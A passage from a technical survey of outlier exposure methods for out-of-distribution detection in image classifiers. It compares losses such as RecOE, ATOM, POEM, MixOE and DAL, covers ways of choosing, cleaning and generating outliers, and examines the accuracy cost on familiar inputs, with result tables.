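For each input, RecOE scales the feature vector to length 1 and subtracts a running mean, with a separate mean for each subspace. It then projects the result $\hat{z}$ onto the subspace and measures what is lost:

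$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat{z}_j - U_j U_j^\top \hat{z}_j \rVert^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{aux}\}$$

The columns of the matrix $U_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace $j$. The score is $E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$, and a low value suggests an OOD input. Suppose the features are two-dimensional, both means are zero, the ID subspace is the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace is the vertical axis. The feature (0.8, 0.6) then has errors of $E_{\text{in}} = 0.36$ in the ID subspace and $E_{\text{aux}} = 0.64$ in the outlier subspace, so its score is 0.28. The feature (0.6, 0.8) has a score of −0.28.

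Three terms join cross-entropy during training:

- A fitting term lowers the reconstruction error of ID inputs in the ID subspace and of outliers in the outlier subspace.
- A separation term, $\max(0, m - E_j)$, penalises any input that the opposite subspace reconstructs too well.
- An orthogonality term, $\lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}} \rVert_F^2$, discourages directions that the two subspaces share.

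Training updates the network and both subspaces together. Each subspace starts with half of its directions and gains the rest in stages, ending with 64 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet-1K. The margins $m$ are 0.5 and 5, respectively. The squared distance between a vector of length 1 and a mean of length at most 1 is at most 4, so it never reaches the ImageNet margin and the separation term never switches off.

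RecOE's gains over OE are much larger than AOE's. On CIFAR-10, the average missed share fell from 13.8% to 4.4%, and the AUROC rose from 97.5% to 98.7%. On ImageNet-1K, the missed share fell from 61.9% to 36.3%, and the AUROC rose from 81.6% to 91.1%. The CIFAR-10 gain came mostly from Places365 scenes, where OE missed 44.9% and RecOE missed 8.3%. Fine-tuning took 18% longer per epoch.

Removing the separation term raised the missed share on CIFAR-10 to 29.2%, and removing the fitting term raised it to 14.9%. The orthogonality term hardly mattered; without it, the missed share was 4.8%. The outlier subspace contributes surprisingly little, as a version trained and tested with only the ID subspace missed 38.2% on ImageNet, two points more than the full method.

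RecOE can also train only the subspaces and leave the classifier frozen. Trained this way, it missed 46.8% of unfamiliar inputs on ImageNet, still well below OE's rate, and each epoch took about a tenth of the time. This would suit a deployed model whose predictions must not change. However, Mahalanobis++, a score based on feature distances that needs no outliers, missed 49.5% on the same network and had almost the same AUROC, so the outliers add little in this setting.

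The main caveat is that RecOE did not clearly beat OE when the ID data and the outliers came from the same source. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE missed fewer OOD images than OE (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was five points lower (80.8% against 85.8%). Part of its usual advantage may therefore come from differences between the ID and outlier datasets that are unrelated to the classes.

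### Choosing between the losses

| Method | Loss on outliers | Matching score | Added settings | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy margins | Squared hinge on low energy | Energy | Two margins, λ | Ignores class certainty; can fail on outliers unlike those in training |
| Objectosphere | Uniform target plus squared feature length | MSP × feature length | Minimum length ξ, λ | Needs features that keep their length; little evidence from large networks |
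| Extra class | Cross-entropy with the label K + 1 | Highest probability among the K ordinary classes | λ | Misses unknown inputs that are closer to the ID classes than to the outliers |
| MCD | Entropy difference between two heads | Distance between the heads' predictions | Second head, mixed unlabelled data | Weak training signal when both heads are confident |
| AOE | Pull towards softened predictions | MSP or energy | Starting temperature, α | Small gains in most tests; little benefit from outliers that resemble no class |
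| RecOE | Reconstruction errors in two subspaces | Difference between the errors | Subspace size, margin, two loss weights | Lower AUROC than OE when ID data and outliers share a source |

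## Choosing, mining and generating the outliers

Every loss in the last two sections needs a set of outliers, and the choice of set can matter more than the choice of loss. In one comparison described below, replacing one set of photographs with another changed the average AUROC on the harder tests by five points with the same loss.

The first step is to find real outliers and remove those that overlap with the ID classes or the test data. A practitioner can then select the most useful ones, extend the collection, or generate artificial outliers instead. Unlabelled inputs from a deployed system are another source, but they include both known and new classes, so they need their own methods.

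### Variety and size

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, using some of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which would be about 17% for random guessing because their tests contain one OOD image for every five ID images.

| CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers | AUPR (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5 |
| 30 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 85.3 |

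Adding more classes after that barely helped. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the number of images probably grew with the number of classes, and this test alone can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more images.

Two other results from the same paper better separate the effects of the number and variety of outliers. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, as its outliers hardly improved on an ordinary one. But the same number of images from 80 Million Tiny Images was nearly enough, even though fine-tuning repeated each one about 20 times. Tens of thousands of varied images are therefore a reasonable target.

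The choice between two broad collections may matter little. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg books raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

### Easy cues

A network will reduce the outlier loss in whatever way is easiest. If every outlier has some superficial trait that the ID data lacks, the network can learn to detect that trait without learning anything about the classes.

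Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to images and using the results as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. With text, they got much better detection after processing the outliers to look more like the ID data. For example, one of their language models read lowercase newspaper text character by character, so they converted its Wikipedia outliers to lowercase and removed any character that the newspaper text did not contain. Otherwise a single capital letter would have been enough to identify an outlier.

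With images, the likely cues are resolution, compression, cropping and colour processing, so both collections should go through the same processing steps, starting from the original files. A simple check is to train a small model to separate ID images from outliers using only colour histograms or tiny patches. If the small model succeeds easily, the large network can probably use the same shortcut.

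The training outliers don't have to resemble the ones the detector will encounter. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ordinary photographs as outliers, the AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. A good collection includes outliers close to the ID data and others far from it, rather than only difficult ones. When the same researchers gave more weight to the outliers with the highest loss, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise.

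### 300K Random Images against 15 million photographs

Researchers usually replace the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images with 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset released by Hendrycks and colleagues. CIFAR was drawn from the same parent collection, so its images have the same size and general look as these outliers, which removes many easy cues for telling them apart.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared it with YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million photographs from the website Flickr. They trained ResNet-18 networks with OE and used the maximum logit as the score. Besides the usual OOD sets, they ran open-set tests, in which the classifier learns some classes and must detect others from the same dataset or a closely related one (AUROC, %):

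| Test | No outliers | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against six OOD sets, average | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| of these, Places365 scenes | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| of these, iSUN (resized scenes) | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four | 92.5 | 96.3 | 90.4 |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes against 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 91.8 | 98.7 | 89.3 |
| Some Tiny ImageNet classes against the rest | 81.3 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

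On the usual OOD sets, average results with 300K Random Images and YFCC-15M as outliers differed by one point. On the open-set tests, the average was 93.6% with 300K Random Images and 88.6% with YFCC-15M, which is 50 times larger. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers averaged 90.3% on these tests, so using YFCC-15M was worse than using no outliers.

Wang, Vaze and Han attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and the test outliers. To measure it, they took each OOD test image, found its nearest neighbours among the training outliers in the network's feature space, and averaged the distances. Detection got worse as this distance grew, and a second distance measure gave the same pattern. The explanation also fits the Places365 result, since many Flickr photographs show scenery.

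However, 300K Random Images also looks more like the ID data than YFCC-15M does. In the CIFAR open-set tests, the new classes come from the same parent collection as the known ones, so images that resemble the ID data also tend to resemble the test outliers. These tests therefore can't show which similarity matters more. Similarity to the ID data is the more useful guide in practice, because practitioners can check it before any unfamiliar input arrives.

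### When no broad collection is close enough

Finding suitable outliers is harder for larger images and finer classes. Wang, Vaze and Han also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on species of bird, models of car and types of aircraft. They used either the Places scenes or YFCC-15M as outliers. The new classes in the table are the ones most similar to the known classes (AUROC, %):

| Known classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC-15M |
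|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

OE made detection worse in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 16 points. As with the Places365 model, the network can achieve a low outlier loss without learning finer distinctions, in this case by telling birds from scenery. That explains why OE didn't help, but not why it made detection so much worse. The network may have relied less on details that had helped to separate the species, but the experiments don't test this.

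Photographs of species outside the training list, preferably from the same source as the training images, would be more promising outliers for a bird classifier. A small collection of these should probably take priority over millions of general photographs.

### Removing overlap

An outlier that really belongs to a training class gives the network contradictory targets. An outlier that also appears in the test data makes the results look better than they are. Cleaning takes four steps:

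1. **Compare the labels.** This is possible when the outliers have labels, as in ImageNet-22K. Matching names isn't enough, however, because a pickup truck is also a truck. Parent and child categories need checking too, for instance in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels.
2. **Compare the images.** Image hashes find exact copies, and distances between features find close ones. For a collection without labels, this step has to do most of the work.
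3. **Inspect the outliers that the ordinary classifier labels most confidently.** Some are confident mistakes, which are valuable for training. Others are real members of a class and should go.
4. **Repeat the comparison with the OOD test sets, and clean those as well.** Before testing their house-number classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues removed icons of numbers from a set of emojis. They also removed letters such as "O" and "l" from a set of photographed characters, because these can pass for digits.

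A fair test requires at least removing the test images from the outliers. Testing how the detector handles kinds of input it has never seen also requires removing the test classes. For a deployed system, there is no reason to hold such classes back, and any junk inputs its operators already expect belong in the outlier collection.

A little leftover overlap does little harm under random sampling. If 1% of the outliers are really ID images, the ideal top probability in the earlier ten-class example (λ = 0.5, clean labels) is still 0.996. Overlap does more harm when a method selects the outliers that look most familiar. Suppose 4,000 of 400,000 candidates are really ID images, and all of them rank among the 10,000 most familiar-looking. If the method keeps those 10,000, ID images make up 40% of the selection, and the ideal top probability falls to 0.85.

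### Mining hard outliers: ATOM

Random sampling spends much of its effort on outliers that the network already handles well. Outlier mining instead selects those near the boundary between ID data and outliers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, train a network with an extra class for outliers, and each epoch goes as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 outliers at random.
2. Compute the probability that the current network gives each one of belonging to the extra class.
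3. Sort them from the lowest probability to the highest, so that the most familiar-looking come first.
4. Skip a fraction q of the list and keep the next 100,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the labelled data and the selected outliers. Half of each batch stays clean, and the outliers in the other half get tiny pixel changes that make them look as familiar as possible to the network.

Using held-out outliers, Chen and colleagues chose a q of 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 model therefore trains on ranks 50,001 to 150,000. The CIFAR-100 model trains on ranks 200,001 to 300,000, so it skips the harder half of the candidates. The easiest quarter was a bad choice on every dataset they tried. The very hardest candidates may work badly partly because they include leftover ID images, which a positive q skips.

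The pixel changes in step 5 protect against deliberate attacks. When an attacker could alter the OOD images in this way, a CIFAR-10 detector trained with OE missed 99.9% of them, while one trained with ATOM missed 20.6%. On unaltered OOD images, the average share missed fell from 3.7% with OE to 1.7% with ATOM on CIFAR-10, and from 49.2% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100.

A version of ATOM trained without the pixel changes did about as well on unaltered images, so the attack training does not explain those gains. But ATOM also replaces OE's uniform target with an extra class, so comparing it with OE doesn't isolate the effect of mining.

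### Mining under uncertainty: POEM

Early in training, the network's estimate of the boundary is rough, so a method that always takes the outliers closest to that estimate may keep selecting from the wrong region. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) addresses this with Thompson sampling, a standard technique for making decisions under uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws one plausible model at random, acts as if it were correct, and then updates the range of plausible models.

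In POEM, the model is a linear function of the network's features, $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, whose value is zero at the boundary. The boundary score is $-|f(x)|$, so it is highest for outliers near the boundary. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector $w$ from the current distribution of plausible weights.
2. Score a random pool of outliers and keep the highest-scoring ones, as many as there are ID training images.
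3. Train the network for one epoch with cross-entropy and the energy margins of Liu and colleagues.
4. Store the latest features of ID images and selected outliers in a queue of fixed length, and use them to update the distribution of $w$.

The update is Bayesian linear regression. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the stored features and $y$ holds their target values, then

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sigma^{-2} A^{-1}\Phi y,\; A^{-1}\right), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

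where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the targets and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $w$ before any data. The variance of $f(x)$ is $\phi(x)^\top A^{-1} \phi(x)$, which is large for features unlike those in the queue.

Suppose the estimate of $f$ is 1 for one outlier, with almost no uncertainty, and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 2. A greedy method always picks the first. Under Thompson sampling, the second has the sampled value closer to zero in about a quarter of the draws, so it is sometimes included in training, which gives information about its actual value.

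Ming and colleagues report that POEM missed 42.0% fewer unfamiliar inputs than the best greedy method on CIFAR-10, and 24.2% fewer on CIFAR-100. The greedy method had already reduced the share missed, so the absolute changes may be small. A fall from 2% to 1.2%, for example, would be a 40% reduction.

### Filling the gap between datasets: MixOE

Mining can only select from what the collection contains. MixOE, short for Mixture Outlier Exposure, creates intermediate examples by blending ID images with outliers. It was designed for classes that differ in fine details, for which general outliers are far too easy. Each training step works like this:

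1. Pair a labelled image $x$ with an outlier $x'$ and draw a random mixing weight $a$ between 0 and 1.
2. Blend them into $a x + (1-a) x'$, or paste a rectangle of one image into the other.
3. Blend the targets in the same proportion, so that the correct class gets $a + (1-a)/K$ and every other class gets $(1-a)/K$.
4. Add the cross-entropy on the blend to the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images.

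With ten classes and $a$ = 0.7, the target is 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others. This is meant to make confidence fall gradually from the ID data to the outliers, so that it is already lower for inputs in between. But blending a bird with a street doesn't produce an unknown species of bird, and the network may just learn to estimate how much of an image comes from the outlier. In Regmi's CIFAR comparison, discussed below, MixOE missed far more OOD images than plain OE.

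### Widening the collection: DAL

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a bound on how well OE can do on outliers that differ from the training ones. Let $R$ be the expected loss on ID data plus α times the expected outlier loss on the test outliers. Under certain assumptions, the trained weights $\hat{w}$ satisfy, with high probability,

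$$R(\hat{w}) \leq \min_w\left[R_{\text{ID}}(w) + \alpha R_{\text{aux}}(w)\right] + \alpha L\, W(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{aux}}) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

The first term is the best achievable loss on ID data and training outliers. In the second term, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move to match the test outliers. $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change as an input moves. The last two terms shrink as the numbers of ID images ($n$) and training outliers ($m$) grow.

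The bound gives one reason why size alone doesn't make a collection of outliers good. Increasing the number of outliers from 300,000 to 15 million makes the last term about seven times smaller but doesn't change $W$.

Their method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains on the worst outliers within a distance ρ of the real ones. The term with $W$ then becomes $\alpha L \max(W - \rho, 0)$. If the test outliers are 5 units away and ρ is 3, only 2 units count. But the first term now contains the worst loss within that distance, which rises with ρ. A very large ρ trains the network to be unsure about everything near the outliers, which may include ID images.

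Searching over all distributions within distance ρ is impossible, but an equivalent problem needs only a search around each outlier. In each training step, DAL does the following:

1. Compute the features of a batch of outliers and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Adjust each perturbation in ten gradient steps, to raise the outlier loss while paying a cost γ per unit of length.
3. Raise γ if the perturbations are longer than ρ on average, and lower it if they are shorter.
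4. Train the network on labelled images and the perturbed features, with the usual uniform target for the latter.

The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this procedure, because it assumes a fixed measure of distance, while the algorithm perturbs features that change throughout training. A network could, for instance, make the perturbations harmless by scaling its features up. Nobody can calculate $W$ for unseen outliers either, so ρ still has to be tuned.

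### Do mining and widening help?

Wang, Fang and colleagues compared these methods on the same Wide ResNet, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. The table shows the percentage missed. The first two columns are averages over five OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 33.2 | 69.8 | 50.5 |
| OE | 4.7 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
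| Energy margins | 3.5 | 36.3 | – |
| ATOM | 2.8 | 37.8 | – |
| POEM | 2.8 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| DAL | 2.7 | 29.7 | 25.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from having outliers at all. On CIFAR-10, OE reduces error by about 28 points, and the best refinement reduces it by two more.

POEM uses the energy margins, so its proper baseline is the energy-margin row. Against that baseline, mining accounts for less than one point on CIFAR-10 and about one and a half on CIFAR-100. POEM's advantage over ATOM's simpler selection is also much smaller here than in the original figures, at about 1% of the missed share on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the ID data, POEM did worse than plain OE. The energy loss may be responsible, since it showed the same weakness in earlier comparisons.

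DAL has the best results in all three columns. It keeps OE's loss, so the comparison with OE is fairly direct, and it also helped on near-OOD images. Some caution is needed because Wang, Fang and colleagues searched over values for five of DAL's settings and trained it for 50 epochs, while the other methods kept their suggested setups. The gain on CIFAR-100 was also uneven. The missed share fell from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on Places365 scenes. For someone with a working OE pipeline, DAL is worth trying before mining, though better outliers may help more than either.

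### Outliers from a generative adversarial network

Generated outliers would avoid the search for a collection altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues reran Lee and colleagues' method, which trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside the classifier, with default settings and one model for all OOD sets. They then fine-tuned the resulting classifier with OE on real images:

| ID data | Measure (%) | Ordinary training | With GAN images | GAN images, then OE |
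|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID images flagged | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID images flagged | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The GAN images raised AUROC slightly but didn't reliably reduce false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Real outliers helped far more. The last column combines both sources, so it doesn't isolate the effect of real outliers. But OE alone reached an AUROC of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 in the main experiments, with a slightly different network, so the GAN stage probably contributed little. These GANs also couldn't reliably produce larger images or text, so the comparison covers only CIFAR.

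### Outliers in feature space: VOS and NPOS

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) generates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. During training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws many samples, and keeps only those with very low likelihood. An extra loss trains the network to separate these outliers from real ID features by their energy.

Low-likelihood samples still lie close to the classes. In a class with 128 independent features, each with a variance of 1, a typical sample lies about 11.3 units from the class mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples lies about 14 units away. Virtual outliers thus surround each class, but they carry no information about the directions in which real unfamiliar images tend to lie.

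VOS did worse than training on real outliers in the comparison by Wang, Fang and colleagues. It missed 33.6% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, while OE missed 4.7% and 43.1% with the same architecture. VOS also did worse than the energy score of an ordinary classifier, which missed 33.2% and 69.8%.

Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) drops the assumption that each class is Gaussian. It finds ID examples whose nearest neighbours are unusually far away, treats them as the edge of the data, and adds random noise to their features. It then keeps the noisy copies that lie farthest from the ID data. This suits irregularly shaped classes, but the outliers still come only from the ID features. The main tests of NPOS compare it with methods that use no outliers, so they don't show that it beats a good collection of real outliers.

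### Diffusion-generated images

Text-to-image diffusion models can turn such points into pictures. One approach trains the classifier's features to align with the text embeddings of the class names, then picks points in sparse regions around each class and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from each. The results can be odd variants of familiar objects, such as something that closely resembles a jellyfish but isn't one.

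The great practical advantage of diffusion images over artificial features is that people can look at them and remove any that show a known class. The method takes more computation, because a large model has to generate every outlier. It also depends on outside data, since the diffusion model was trained on an enormous collection of web images. As with NPOS, most comparisons are with detectors that use no outliers, and there is little evidence that diffusion images work better than real ones under equal conditions.

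### Outliers made from the training images

Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers by damaging the training images themselves. The method, ASCOOD, uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel to find the pixels that matter most for the prediction. It then changes only those, and leaves the background and general style as they were. Three of the options are:

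- Shuffle the most important pixels among themselves. This worked best on CIFAR-100, with 10% of the pixels.
- Shuffle randomly chosen pixels, which was enough on CIFAR-10, with 20% of them.
- Add a multiple of the gradient to the important pixels, which worked best for types of aircraft and models of car.

These outliers share the ID data's camera, resolution and backgrounds, so they avoid many of the easy cues in outside collections. Regmi compared ASCOOD with OE trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet outliers (missed share, %):

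| OOD set | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, ASCOOD | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.3 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 2.7 | 6.7 | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| iSUN | 38.0 | 0.9 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| Textures | 10.7 | 10.9 | 56.1 | 53.1 |
| Places365 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 66.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 19.5 | 7.7 | 46.8 | 29.9 |

ASCOOD beat this version of OE on average, but on CIFAR-10 its whole advantage came from handwritten digits and resized scenes. On the other three sets, OE missed 8.8% on average and ASCOOD missed 12.0%. On CIFAR-100, ASCOOD was ahead on every set, though by only three points on Textures.

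The conditions were not fully equal either, because ASCOOD used recent scores designed to improve detection after training, and Regmi doesn't specify the score used for OE. None of the five sets is near-OOD. Tiny ImageNet may also be a weak choice of outliers for CIFAR, given how well 300K Random Images did in other tests.

One ablation suggests that other parts of the method also matter. Adding Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 training images gave a missed share of 8.6%, almost as good as the best version, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found noisy images useless as outliers. On CIFAR-100, the best noise setting missed 42.6%, so the choice of pixels made a clear difference there.

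The aircraft and car tests are more relevant to near-OOD detection. Regmi held out 10 of 100 aircraft types and 46 of 196 car models as the new classes. Adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 89.8% on the aircraft and 91.9% on the cars, compared with 83.9% and 85.4% for shuffling the important pixels. Adding the gradient raises the logit of the class that the image is supposed to stop resembling, yet subtracting it did worse on both datasets. These tests did not include OE with real outliers, so they show only which kind of damage works best.

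The strength of the change needs tuning. Regmi also trained a classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds, with most birds in front of a matching background. The OOD images were backgrounds without birds. At a strength of 10, the detector missed 35.7% of these images because the change was too weak and the outliers still overlapped with the real birds. A strength of 30 cut this to 17.3%, and gradually lowering the strength from 300 to 30 during training cut it to 11.4%.

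### Near-OOD outliers for CIFAR-100

A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with OE on general photographs barely gets better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Generated outliers that are very close to the ID data might help. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN to produce images that look like CIFAR-100 but belong to none of its classes.

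Two terms in the generator's loss serve this purpose. One keeps the generated images visually similar to the training images, as measured by the features of a pre-trained network. The other rewards disagreement among six classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is log 2, or 0.69, when three classifiers assign all their probability to one class and the other three to another, and zero when all six split their probability equally between the same two classes. They kept only images with values between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude both ordinary members of the classes and images too unlike them.

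They mainly wanted harder test data, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did find the images hard, with an AUROC of only 56.4%. They also used them as training outliers for OE and compared them with two real datasets (ResNet-50, AUROC, %):

| Training outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| SVHN | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 | – | 83.1 |
| Generated near-OOD images | 87.0 | 81.7 | 84.4 |

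The generated images gave the best result on every test set, and the order was the same with a Wide ResNet. The real outliers they beat came from SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each and are poor outliers for CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues did not compare the generated images with a large, varied collection such as 300K Random Images.

The most interesting result is the gain on CIFAR-10, which was 2.7 points with the ResNet-50 and 3.8 with the Wide ResNet, compared with 0.3 points when Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images. The networks and training differ, so this is only weak evidence that outliers close to the training data can help more than varied ones. Generating the images also takes a lot of computation, since the method needs six classifiers and a search over several GANs. A sensible next test would mix the generated images with a broad collection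 of real ones, because near outliers alone may leave the detector weaker on plainly different inputs.

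## What the training costs on familiar inputs

In theory, outlier exposure (OE) doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs, because the ideal prediction keeps the same top class. In practice, accuracy on balanced data usually changes by less than one percentage point. Accuracy on rare classes can drop more, and OE can leave a classifier underconfident on familiar inputs.

### Accuracy on balanced data

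The published figures disagree even about the direction of the change. Hendrycks and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 5.16%. Fine-tuning it with OE raised the error to 5.27%, but training with OE from the start lowered it to 4.26%. In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found a small loss with OE on all three datasets (accuracy on ID test images, %, average of three runs):

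| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.06 | 77.25 | 86.37 |
| OE | 94.63 | 76.84 | 85.82 |
| MCD | 94.95 | 75.83 | 86.12 |
| MixOE | 94.55 | 75.13 | 85.71 |
| UDG | 92.36 | 71.54 | 68.11 |

OE's drop in accuracy is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of OE's accuracy was 0.42 points, about as large as the drop.

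Several differences between the two studies might matter. Hendrycks and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with dropout and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the parent collection of CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and took their outliers for CIFAR from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen to exclude anything related to CIFAR. Outliers from the parent collection might help a network learn features that are also useful for CIFAR.

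That can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the same parent collection with a ResNet-18, and accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 fell from 93.45% to 92.81%. The 0.9-point gain from training with OE from the start was measured on only one architecture, so it's safer to plan for a loss of about half a point.

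UDG (unsupervised dual grouping) is designed to take an unlabelled collection that mixes ID images with outliers and separate the two. Zhang and colleagues' collections contained no ID classes, so every image that UDG put in the ID group was a mistake. This may explain its 18-point loss on ImageNet-200. MCD, the method with two disagreeing heads, also accepts mixed collections but doesn't have to sort them, and it lost much less.

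### Where the losses come from

The losses must therefore come from how real networks learn. When a network has limited capacity, training it to flatten its predictions on outliers may remove a feature that separates two ID classes. Brief fine-tuning with a low learning rate changes the weights only slightly, which fits the loss of only 0.11 points.

Outliers that resemble the ID classes could make this conflict worse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the version of ATOM without pixel changes, which mines familiar-looking outliers, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for OE. But ATOM also adds an extra class, and the network can wrongly assign ID images to it, so mining may not be responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues also saw almost no loss of accuracy when they used 80 Million Tiny Images, which probably contains many pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes.

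Batch normalisation may also reduce accuracy on familiar inputs. These layers rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. If a batch holds 128 labelled images and 256 outliers, two thirds of the values used to compute those statistics come from outliers. Wang and colleagues argue that such mixed statistics suit detection but not classification. They therefore add a second set of normalisation layers and a second final layer, and fine-tune both on ID data alone. On a version of CIFAR-100 with many rare classes, this raised accuracy from 40.3% to 43.1%.

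But the fine-tuning stage also used logit adjustment, a correction for rare classes. Adding logit adjustment to plain OE, without separate normalisation layers, raised accuracy by almost as much, from 39.3% to 42.1%. So mixed statistics are probably a minor cause.

### Choosing λ and the batch ratio

None of this requires the OOD test sets. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Set aside as many labelled images as possible for validation. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 points with 1,000 images and 0.2 with 10,000. Zhang and colleagues hold out 1,000 CIFAR images, too few to measure a half-point loss reliably. Comparing two networks on the same images helps, because much of the error is shared.
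2. Reserve validation outliers whose classes appear in neither the training outliers nor the test sets. Zhang and colleagues use 20 held-out classes from Tiny ImageNet for their CIFAR models. Include some that resemble the ID data, where a large λ can do harm.
3. Train the ordinary classifier several times to see how much its accuracy varies by chance, and decide how large a loss is acceptable.
4. Train with λ at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Discard any value that costs too much accuracy, and keep the one that detects the validation outliers best.

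Accuracy will rarely decide the matter, since it barely moved in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sweep over the same five values.

The batch ratio matters even less as long as the code averages the two losses separately. Otherwise, the ratio also changes the effective λ, and the two settings need tuning together. Two outliers per labelled image is a sensible start.

### Supervision adaptation

Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that fixed targets for outliers distract the network from classification. They start from the mutual information between inputs and labels in a mixture of ID data and outliers. They combine a lower bound on it with a set of binary problems, each of which separates one class from the mixture. After several simplifications, the loss is

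$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\left[-\sum_k s_k \log p_k - H(p)\right]$$

where $s_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the labelled data, and the second average covers ID inputs and outliers together.

If the classes are balanced, the bracket equals $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$. These are the terms used in label smoothing and the confidence penalty, here applied to every input. With the default settings, outliers make up 5% of the data and α is 0.2, so their total weight is 0.01, compared with 0.5 in OE. Nearly all of the extra term's weight is therefore on ID images.

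With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, accuracy was (%):

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, adapted | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| VGG19 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
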